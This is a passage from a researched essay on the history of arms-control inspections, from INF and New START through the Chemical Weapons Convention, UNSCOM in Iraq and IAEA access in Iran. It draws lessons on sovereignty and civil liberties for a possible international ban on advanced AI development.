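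On the evening of March 9, Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, ordered photographs and asked them to open the canister. They opened it. Two more missiles left that day after outside measurements but without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures, and by the end of the month the machine was scanning railcars. Lifflander (2015), recalling the "Votkinsk missile crisis" in The Moscow Times, called it a "rare low point" in carrying out the treaty.

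Peterson could not stop a train, and the inspectors could only record what was happening and tell Washington. Most arms inspectors can do no more than that. Their presence was still useful because a government could not secretly send missiles past them without the agreed scan. The United States knew about the refusal at once and could decide how seriously to take it.

The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban had no end date and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, until that treaty expired in December 2009.

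### What New START limited

New START replaced START I and took effect in February 2011. It required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk plant, so that American satellites could follow it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty did not bring back the monitors at the plant.

Critics thought New START far too weak. START I had twelve types of inspections and exhibitions. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that only two of START I's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* replied that inspectors could now count the warheads actually on a missile. Under START I, they had only checked that a missile carried no more than the maximum for its type.

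Under New START, inspectors got a better look at the missiles they examined than before, but they had fewer kinds of inspection and no permanent post at the missile factory. This counts against the prediction that inspection keeps growing once it begins, because two governments with long experience of it chose to cut it back.

New START set three limits, which both sides had to meet by February 2018. The 2012 figures come from the U.S. State Department's *The New START Treaty*, and the 2018 figures come from the two governments, as reported by the Arms Control Association.

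| | Limit | US, March 2012 | Russia, March 2012 | US, February 2018 | Russia, February 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,737 | 1,492 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 812 | 494 | 652 | 527 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,040 | 881 | 800 | 779 |

Under New START, each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found no warheads to count. The treaty did not limit or track warheads in storage.

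### A database with spot checks

Each government had to send the other its first figures within 45 days of New START taking effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Understanding the New START Agreement* (2017). After that, they exchanged a full database every six months, showing where the weapons were and which were in maintenance or retired.

Every long-range missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, a permanent code that the owning government applied using its own technology. Between database exchanges, the two governments sent each other notifications of 43 types. For example, each had to notify the other whenever one of its heavy bombers left its home country for more than 24 hours. The U.S. Department of Defense form for reporting a change has fields for the location, the date and the identifiers of the weapons concerned.

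Inspectors could therefore check the database by reading the codes at a base. If they found a missile listed elsewhere, the host government would have to explain it. They did not need to see every missile, because the host could not know which base they would choose next.

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight could be Type Two, at places with only non-deployed ones, such as storage sites. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.

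### Counting warheads without seeing them

The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets the rules for a Type One inspection; the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, hosts a copy. Under these rules, a rival's officers could stand a few meters from a nuclear weapon but learn almost nothing except how many warheads it carried.

The inspectors landed at an agreed airport and had up to four hours to name the base they wanted to inspect. Within an hour of their naming it, the host had to stop anyone there from removing missiles, opening a closed silo, or starting to add or remove warheads, and had to keep submarines in port. The inspectors then chose one missile at the base.

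If the missile was in a silo, inspectors could use satellite navigation to confirm that the host had brought them to the right silo. The host supplied the receivers, but the inspectors had first tested them at two known points, one chosen by each side, and sealed them. The reading normally had to match the silo's declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 meters north to south.

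The inspectors watched from nearby as the host opened the silo. The host could remove the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and drive it to another building while the inspectors followed. The inspectors checked that the building held no other warheads, then waited outside and guarded or sealed the exits while the host's crew covered the warheads out of sight.

Each warhead had to have its own cover, as NTI's *New START Treaty* explains. The covers hid the warheads' exact shape but not their number. Each inspector could look for up to 15 minutes from within five meters and compare the count with the number the host had declared for that missile. Afterwards, the team could search the room for any warhead the crew had hidden during the preparations.

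Some objects on the front section were not warheads, and the host had to satisfy the inspectors that these were non-nuclear. It could choose to do so with a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. The host's escorts first took two readings of the natural background at least 50 meters away. If the average of these was *B*, the threshold was

*T* = *B* + 4√*B*, rounded up.

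With an average background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. The escorts then took two readings beside the object, at a point the inspectors chose. If their average was no higher than the threshold, the object counted as non-nuclear. (The two governments agreed on different multipliers for objects that stayed on the missile during the test.)

The multiplier of four allows for random variation in neutron counts. When both averages come from background alone, they typically differ by about √*B*, so a harmless object would exceed the threshold only about once in 30,000 tests. The escorts pointed the detector at objects they said were not warheads, so the inspectors never got a reading that could help them work out a warhead's design.

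The host controlled almost everything else. Its escorts took any photographs with the host's camera, and inspectors could not use personal electronics at the site.

### The operating record

Both governments used all 18 inspections in the first year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one a day or so later (Air & Space Forces Magazine). On February 14, 2012, an American team arrived in Moscow just as a Russian team arrived in the United States.

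The totals below cover both countries and come from official figures. The last row is from the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, which used State Department data.

| Period since February 2011 | Inspections | Notifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 36 | 1,800 |
| To February 2018 | 252 | more than 14,700 |
| To early 2020 | 328 | 19,852 |

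New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, or 252 between them over seven years, and they appear to have used every one. That period includes 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and an anonymous Russian defense official threatened to stop the inspections. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

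The contrast with challenge inspections probably arises because a government that requests a challenge inspection has to accuse another government of cheating. A New START inspection implied no suspicion, and a government that skipped one gave up information while its rival went on collecting it.

President Trump called New START "one-sided" in 2017, and in 2018 Russia objected to how the United States had altered some submarine launchers and bombers. Trump's complaint was about the treaty's terms and Russia's was about compliance. Neither was about inspectors exceeding their powers under the treaty.

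### What protected each side's sovereignty

Reciprocity gave each government a reason to behave well as a host and as a guest. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders at Votkinsk flew there to see it for themselves. Equal quotas also prevented either side from wearing the other down with constant visits.

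The sites open to inspection were also fixed, and the two governments exchanged maps marking each site's boundaries. New START inspectors could not demand access to another place on suspicion alone. START I had allowed inspections of suspect sites. Dropping them protected military secrets but left each government to rely on satellites and spies to find any missile hidden elsewhere.

Limits on what inspectors could examine protected secrets more than confidentiality rules did. INF inspectors could disclose what they learned only with permission from the government that had sent them. This rule kept Soviet secrets from the public but left Washington free to use them. The design of the SS-25 was protected because inspectors were only allowed to measure the missile's stages.

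New START was also set to expire after ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. Either side could leave on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. The treaty created no permanent inspectorate whose staff might want to prolong its existence. Disputes went to a commission of the two governments, where neither could outvote the other. A treaty between two states therefore could not produce what Vyshinsky had feared in 1947, an international authority run by a hostile majority.

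A worldwide AI ban would probably lose the protection that comes from states inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 33 arms control treaties and found that states inspect each other directly in 95 percent of the bilateral arrangements. Treaties with many members use international inspectors far more often, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organize. The United States and China could copy New START in a bilateral deal, but other countries would then have to trust the results or find another way to check.

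The INF Treaty was a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union, but its inspections also covered their missile bases in seven smaller European countries that were not parties to it. The protocol recorded assurances that these countries had agreed. Britain and West Germany had elected governments that could have refused, but it is hard to believe that East Germany or Czechoslovakia could have refused Moscow in 1987.

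### Missile bases and civilian freedom

These inspections provide little evidence about effects on civilian freedom, because they hardly affected civilians. Drivers leaving the plant of Hercules, a private company, had to pass Soviet inspectors, who could measure large trucks. But the inspectors had no authority to question residents of Magna or search their homes. The treaties did not require either government to watch its own population, so the record does not show whether a government would abuse such a duty.

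The inspections show that monitoring can be very intrusive at one site without spreading to the surrounding town. Up to 30 American military personnel and civilian contractors lived beside a factory that made missiles for use against the United States, but their monitoring was confined to the factory. This was possible because ballistic missiles are too big to build in a small workshop. Advocates of an AI ban can use this precedent as long as dangerous training needs a large building full of chips.

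The two governments also left the hardest problems out of New START. The treaty did not count warheads in storage, which are much easier to hide than missiles in silos, and counting them would have required far more access to secret sites. Each side could accept this because a few hundred extra warheads in a bunker would not have won a nuclear war. A ban on superintelligence could not safely exempt hidden computers in the same way if a single secret project might be enough to build it.

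## What inspection treaties did to rights inside the inspected countries

American and Russian missile inspections hardly affected civilians, but the Chemical Weapons Convention reached ordinary companies. Earlier arms treaties had rarely covered factories, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Law professor John Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) cites the office's estimate that the Convention could open some 10,000 American sites to inspection. Many of them belonged to private firms.

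### From a treaty duty to a factory door

A treaty binds governments, so an OPCW inspector needs a national law to enter a private dye factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention also obliges each member to make violating its ban a crime for everyone on its territory. Implementing laws therefore give officials new powers to enter property and prosecutors new offenses to charge.

Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, U.S. officials must first ask the site's owner or operator for consent, which can be refused "for any reason or no reason". If consent is refused, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection it needs an administrative warrant, which the judge must grant if the site has to report its chemicals and the OPCW chose it by the Convention's rules. The government does not have to show any wrongdoing.

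For a challenge inspection, the U.S. government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion would not be enough without evidence that persuades an American judge. Anyone who knowingly blocks an authorized inspection can go to prison for up to a year.

Much of the Act protects business secrets. Inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the Convention requires it, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. An official who leaks confidential business information can get five years in prison. A company that loses a trade secret can sue the US government, which has to disprove the claim once the company has made a plausible initial case.

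The Act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team, presumably to guard against spying, though the agent's presence may worry some owners. It bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies, who could otherwise have used a treaty visit to look for violations of unrelated laws.

Finally, the president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention gives an accused government no such right, so a president who used this power to block a challenge inspection would probably break the treaty. The power protects military secrets more than it protects citizens. If every member claimed it, challenge inspections would in effect require the accused government's consent.

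Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, passed four years earlier, also requires consent or a warrant but gives owners less protection.

| | United States, 1998 | Australia, 1994 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine inspection without consent | Administrative warrant from a federal judge | Warrant from a magistrate, who must find the inspection reasonably necessary |
| Challenge inspection without consent | Criminal search warrant, with probable cause | Warrant from a magistrate, on the same test as a routine inspection |
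| Harm caused by an international inspector | The victim can sue the US government | The Act does not make Australia liable |
| Use for other investigations | Environmental and workplace safety staff may not join the visit | After a criminal search under the Act, officials may pass seized items to other agencies |

Australian officials with a warrant may use reasonable force against people as well as property. The official in charge can also order anyone to hand over information needed for Australia's declarations, and anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse can be imprisoned for a year. But the Act also requires international inspections to be as unintrusive as their purpose allows, and officials who leak what they learn face up to two years in prison.

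The two countries joined the same treaty but gave their citizens different rights against it. The Convention allows this by letting a government take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access to a challenged site, provided it does not use those rules to hide a violation.

### The quarrel over the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and American lawyers were asking how it would apply to arms inspectors long before any arrived. The law professor Louis Henkin published a book on the question, *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*, in 1958. According to *Henkin*, a review of the book by Stein (1961), Henkin thought most of a likely inspection system would be constitutional, but searching a home without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment. He also thought effective enforcement did not need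 such searches.

He advised making the national government, and not an international body, responsible for regulating citizens. He expected the burden on them to be no worse than "control of narcotics, or liquor, or firearms, or filled milk". (Filled milk is skimmed milk with vegetable oil added, which federal law then kept out of interstate trade.)

The administrative warrant in the 1998 Act follows a principle from a 1967 Supreme Court case. A San Francisco tenant named Camara had refused to let city housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Court agreed that they needed one, but said a judge could issue it under a reasonable general inspection plan, without evidence against the particular tenant.

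The INF Treaty made the constitutionality of inspections a practical question. Koplow (1988), in *Arms Control Inspection*, concluded that the U.S. Constitution would allow many of the verification procedures then under discussion, but that some would need a warrant and others would be unconstitutional even with one. He wanted negotiators to consider the Fourth Amendment before making promises to Moscow. In *Back to the Future and Up to the Sky* (1991), he similarly concluded that a treaty allowing inspection from the air could be constitutional, but only with certain limits.

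Two supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman, proposed that Congress forbid courts to stop an inspection in advance, leaving the victim of an unconstitutional search to claim damages afterwards. The law professor Ronald Rotunda objected in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998) that money cannot cure an illegal search. He also thought it revealing that supporters who saw a constitutional problem wanted to limit the courts instead of changing the treaty.

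Rotunda also argued that the Convention's loopholes made its searches harder to justify. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for office to pass a drug test. One reason was that candidates could choose the test date and stop using drugs beforehand, so the test would catch hardly anyone. Rotunda saw the same flaw in challenge inspections. Inspectors at the gate may examine departing trucks but not employees' private cars, although a car trunk can hold enough nerve agent to kill many people.

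This difficulty applies to any inspection system. Closing the loophole would mean searching every worker's car, which would make the search both more effective and more intrusive. A court that requires searches to be effective may therefore end up approving broader ones.

Yoo's complaint was about accountability. The Constitution prescribes how officials with significant federal power are appointed, so that voters can ultimately hold someone responsible for them. An OPCW inspector would exercise power over Americans without such an appointment. A warrant does not entirely answer this, because the judge who approves the search does not choose who carries it out. In practice, the Commerce Department hosts and escorts OPCW teams at commercial plants, according to *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, a guide from BIS, the department's export control bureau.

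Politicians settled most of this before any judge had to. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions (Clinton 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The last condition dealt with unreasonable searches. Yoo describes two competing bills to carry out the treaty. The House bill provided warrants only for challenge inspections, while the Senate bill also required consent or a warrant for routine ones. The 1998 Act took the Senate's approach, and its warrant rule was still in the U.S. Code in 2026. In 2006, Congress adopted a similar system of consent or warrants for the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

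The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* predicted that the Supreme Court would strike down the inspection procedures if Congress passed the original bill unchanged. Congress changed the rules, and the Court has never ruled on them, so nobody knows whether the critics were right about the law. But their objections contributed a good deal to the protections that now make American inspections look harmless.

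### *Bond v. United States*

The trouble came from the Act's criminal offense rather than its inspections. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her best friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, which is also toxic, on Amazon. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Bond v. United States*, she went to Haynes's home repeatedly from November 2006 to June 2007. She spread the chemicals on surfaces such as the doorknob, mailbox and car door.

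Haynes usually noticed the powder and avoided it. Her one injury was a minor chemical burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. She complained repeatedly to the local police, who did little. Postal inspectors then put up cameras because of the powder on the mailbox and caught Bond on film.

Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. The weapons charges were possible because the Act defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and counts it as a weapon unless someone has it for a peaceful or other permitted purpose. The penalty is a fine, any number of years in prison, or both. If somebody dies, the penalty is death or life imprisonment.

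Bond pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the trial judge sentenced her to six years. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that she could challenge the law as an intrusion on the powers of the states. According to Marquette Law School's *US Supreme Court Review*, when the case returned she argued that she had not used the chemicals as "chemical weapons" in the Act's sense, and that if the Act did cover her, Congress had no power to pass it.

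The Justice Department answered that the power to make treaties was enough. It relied on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case about a treaty to protect migratory birds, in which the Court held that Congress can pass a law to carry out any valid treaty. This worried people well beyond Pennsylvania because, if the department was right, a president and two-thirds of the Senate could make a treaty on almost any subject and so give Congress authority that the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states.

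All nine justices voted in June 2014 to overturn Bond's conviction on the chemical weapons charges, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), the government's reading would have turned a law about war, assassination and terrorism into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". Roberts wrote that it would cover a parent who thinks of poisoning the goldfish with vinegar.

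The other three justices, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the Act plainly covered what Bond had done and that Congress had therefore gone too far. Willamette Law Online's *Bond v. United States* (2014) lists who joined which opinion. Because the majority read the Act narrowly, it did not have to decide how far the treaty power reaches, the New York Times reported.

Critics of treaties can fairly use this case, because American prosecutors applied a law written to carry out an arms treaty to an assault by a jealous wife. No OPCW inspector was involved. Treating the assault as chemical warfare was not necessary to carry out the Convention, since Pennsylvania already had laws against poisoning people.

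The case was also unusual. The Court found that prosecutors had used the offense only a handful of times, mostly for crimes such as terrorist plots that states do not normally handle alone. Prosecutors overreached, but this was not repression, because Bond had plainly committed a crime and the government was not punishing her for her opinions.

The Supreme Court overturned Bond's conviction, but seven years after her last visit to Haynes's home, which is longer than her sentence. The ruling also rests on how six justices read one statute, so Congress could write a clearer law and raise the constitutional question again. Anyone drafting an AI ban would do well to define the banned activity more narrowly than the chemical weapons statute defines "toxic chemical". A law against possessing computing equipment without a permitted purpose would also tempt prosecutors to charge people whose conduct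 the treaty was not meant to cover.

### Policing plutonium

Some writers in the 1970s predicted much worse harm to civil liberties. Governments then planned to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and burn it in new reactors, which would have put tons of it into commercial traffic. A few kilograms are enough for a bomb. In *Policing Plutonium: The Civil Liberties Fallout* (1975), Russell Ayres argued that the fear of theft would push governments to vet workers, plant informers and watch political groups. He expected the pressure to free the executive from courts and legislatures to grow as the stocks did. If thieves stole any plutonium, he thought the case for ransacking the country to find it would be overwhelming.

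Two years later the journalist Robert Jungk published *Der Atomstaat* (*The Nuclear State*). He thought nuclear power would require such discipline of its workers and such surveillance of its opponents that democracy could not survive it. A scandal broke in West Germany that year and seemed to prove him right. The domestic intelligence service had bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a nuclear industry manager, because it suspected him of links with terrorists. The suspicion was false, but Traube had already lost his job.

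President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial plutonium recycling in 1977, and the American plutonium economy that Ayres feared never arrived. France and Britain did separate large amounts of plutonium from civilian fuel, and both remained democracies, which counts heavily against Jungk's stronger claim. Milder versions of what Ayres and Jungk predicted came true. Nuclear workers in many countries undergo background checks, and in 1976 Britain passed a law to arm the police who guarded its nuclear sites. As far as the public knows, thieves have never taken a bomb's worth of plutonium from a French or British civilian plant, so Ayres's worst case remains untested.

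Both forecasts were mainly about domestic security rather than international inspection. Guards, background checks and wiretaps are meant to stop thieves, terrorists and spies, while IAEA inspectors check whether the government itself is diverting material. The inspectors had no part in bugging Traube's home, and a country without them would still have to protect its plutonium from thieves.

Government secrecy can be harshest where inspectors see least. The American "born secret" rule dates from 1946, more than a decade before the IAEA existed. Israel, which does not open its weapons program to inspectors, imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he described it to a British newspaper. Russia jailed the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992 and again in 1994 for revealing that it was still secretly developing chemical weapons, as Rotunda notes. The Chemical Weapons Convention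 had not yet taken effect. Three examples do not prove that inspection makes governments gentler, but in each case the state punished or restricted people to keep information from outsiders.

Inspection and domestic policing overlap somewhat. The accounts that a government keeps for the IAEA also help it notice a theft, and the Additional Protocol calls for it to find out about some private research. The overlap would be much greater under an AI ban, which would have to stop companies and individuals as well as governments. The ban's effect on liberty would therefore depend at least as much on the domestic policing that worried Ayres as on foreign inspectors.

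### Where courts are not independent

American and Australian owners are protected by judges who can refuse to issue a warrant. A warrant requirement protects owners much less in China, where the Communist Party controls the courts, and a Chinese factory manager who withheld consent "for no reason" would be taking a considerable risk. The Convention's allowance for constitutional rules on searches adds little protection there, since it gives people only the rights that their own legal system will enforce.

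The limits on inspectors still apply in every inspected country, but they mainly protect the host government from foreigners. Managed access keeps inspectors away from much that is unrelated to weapons, and they cannot arrest anyone. The Convention has no complaints procedure for a worker whom the local police interrogate before a visit, and inspectors who spend a few days at a chemical plant are unlikely to hear about the interrogation.

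A government that can already search laboratories whenever it wants gains little legal power from an inspection treaty. The treaty mainly gives it a respectable excuse for searches, and foreign governments that want the treaty to succeed may be slow to object.

No well-documented case has come to light of a government using its duties under the nuclear or chemical weapons treaties as a pretext for repression. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there appears to be no systematic study of how the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members have used their implementing laws, and such a study would have to cover the countries that are hardest to investigate. A government that wanted to silence a scientist could also charge him under an ordinary secrecy law, as Russia did with Mirzayanov, without mentioning the treaty. Bond's misuse of chemicals became famous because American courts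 hear such cases in public and publish their reasons. In a country with closed trials, a worse prosecution under the same kind of law might leave no public trace.

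## What happened when states refused inspectors or accused them of spying

People who work at an inspected site usually have little say over whether inspectors come, but their government can usually send the inspectors home. That power may be the main reason arms inspections have coexisted with national sovereignty. If so, the record is less reassuring about a ban on superintelligence, which might not hold if any government could leave at will. Iraq, Iran and Russia each shut inspectors out, and other states' responses varied widely among the three cases.

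### Iraq: inspection as a condition of the ceasefire

In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers and any material usable in nuclear weapons. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear program. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held, and UNSCOM could on its own authority choose any other location to inspect.

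The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent. Iraq still had to accept the terms formally before the ceasefire took effect, but it did so after losing a war and with foreign troops on its territory. An embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

Iraq began obstructing inspectors within weeks. In June 1991, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors tried to intercept vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment, according to *UNSCOM*, an official United Nations chronology. The UN Security Council responded in August with *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any area, record or vehicle the inspectors wished to see. It also allowed them to fly anywhere in the country. It offered no managed access,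 although UNSCOM, the inspection commission, later agreed to special procedures for sensitive sites.

In September an IAEA team found many documents about Iraq's effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took some of them back and refused to let the team leave with the rest, so the inspectors stayed in the parking lot for four days. According to the United Nations, Iraq let them go after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement by its members. The president also stated that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials it could inspect. Neither the Additional Protocol nor the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspectorate that power, but the Council had granted it to UNSCOM, which was therefore acting within its mandate. Iraq's complaints of spying had more merit.

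### Antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM borrowed experts and equipment from governments, including the US government. By 1996 it was trying to find out how Iraq's security services hid weapons and documents from inspectors, and its leaders agreed to an eavesdropping operation. Inspectors carried commercial scanners that picked up radio traffic from the units directing the concealment.

The same units protected Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), in the Boston Globe, reported that American intelligence had wanted to track his movements. Two days later, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) quoted officials who confirmed that the United States had monitored his innermost security forces on and off for nearly three years. The United States gave UNSCOM the intelligence that concerned disarmament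 and kept the rest, according to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* in Arms Control Today. The newspapers reported that the intelligence helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. American officials replied that UN resolutions had called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and they blamed Iraq for using the same organizations to guard its weapons and its regime.

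In March 1999 the Washington Post revealed a separate operation that UNSCOM's leaders had never approved. UNSCOM's video cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi arms plants and laboratories. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them that could intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. An antenna on the right hill can pick up such links, which aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting because the beam is narrow and runs from hilltop to hilltop.

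None of this helped to find banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control but accepted it because they thought discovery unlikely. They also wanted a source of intelligence that did not depend on a multinational body. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, but neither of the two chairmen he served under, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia. UNSCOM's own technicians noticed strange bursts of radio as American spy planes passed overhead, but could not trace them.

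Gellman's sources were anonymous, and Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But when Gellman asked the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department, none would repeat the government's earlier categorical denial.

The eavesdropping that Washington confirmed is the nearest precedent for a strong state using inspections to dominate another. It collected information under the cover of an inspectorate and, if the newspapers were right about the targets, used it to bomb the government being inspected. The hidden antennas are stronger evidence that a government can infiltrate an inspectorate without the chief inspectors knowing, but nobody has publicly traced a particular air strike to information the antennas collected.

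A UN panel that reviewed the inspections in 1999 recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible instead of borrowing them, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, did so. An AI inspectorate would find this difficult because many of the people who understand large AI clusters work for American or Chinese companies.

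James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said Iraq was unique because other arms control was voluntary, so nobody needed to treat UNSCOM as a precedent. That distinction is fair for New START, but it would not apply to a ban that other countries enforced against a state that had never agreed to it.

### What pressure achieved in Iraq

UNSCOM could not force its way into a site, so each time Iraq blocked inspections, the Security Council or its members had to respond. In November 1997, according to the United Nations, the Council restricted foreign travel by officials who obstructed inspections. The next day Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave. When Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998, the Council suspended its regular reviews of the sanctions until Iraq relented (United Nations chronology). On October 31 Iraq banned the remaining monitoring. Two weeks later Saddam backed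 down when American bombers were already in the air, but Butler soon reported more obstruction.

UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad in December 1998, immediately before American and British aircraft attacked Iraq to punish it for obstructing inspections. Iraq then said it would not discuss letting monitors back until the sanctions ended, and disarmament inspections did not resume until November 2002, almost four years later.

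Sanctions gave Iraq's leaders little incentive to cooperate. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that further revelations about their weapons and continued denial both made it unlikely that the sanctions would end. The embargo also hurt ordinary Iraqis more than it hurt Saddam's circle.

In 2002 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal to back weapons inspectors in Iraq with military force. An American-led multinational force with aircraft and armored cavalry would close the roads and airspace around each site while inspectors searched it. If Iraq still obstructed them, "regime change" would again be an option. This would have been the first modern inspectorate able to compel access by itself, and also the one most open to the charge of domination. The Security Council never created the force.

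Inspectors went back that November under the threat of an American invasion. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and they left in March 2003, days before the invasion began. The occupying forces found none either. Springer reports that the UN panel had already concluded in 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated". So inspections backed by sanctions and force did most of what the Council had asked of them. But Washington remained unconvinced that Iraq had nothing left, and the United States overthrew a government that had largely disarmed. Other governments therefore have reason to doubt that admitting inspectors will protect them from invasion.

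### Iran: access as something to trade

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it, so it could stop applying the Protocol when it liked. Iraq never had that choice about UNSCOM. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council, and resumed in January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, which lifted sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol again in February 2021.

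| Period | What IAEA inspectors could do in Iran |
| --- | --- |
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Visit declared nuclear sites, and other places under the Protocol |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Visit declared nuclear sites |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Visit other places again, plus extra checks under the nuclear deal |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Visit declared nuclear sites, but no longer the workshops that make centrifuges |
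| August 2025 to February 2026 | Visit undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones |
| June to November 2026 | Visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

In February 2021 Iran also stopped following a rule that governments must report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) says that the rule is still legally binding and that no other country with a comparable agreement and a significant nuclear program ignores it.

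On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and on the same day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go there on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

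On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi, the agency's head, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, because that agreement, unlike the Protocol, was fully in force. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would restart. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on November 20, the day the IAEA's Board asked for a full account of its uranium.

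Iran allowed some inspections and refused others. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), published in late February, inspectors had by then visited every undamaged site at least once, except an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material. Iran argued that the threat of further attack made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" at the remaining sites. Grossi answered that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The United States and Israel attacked again the day after the report's date.

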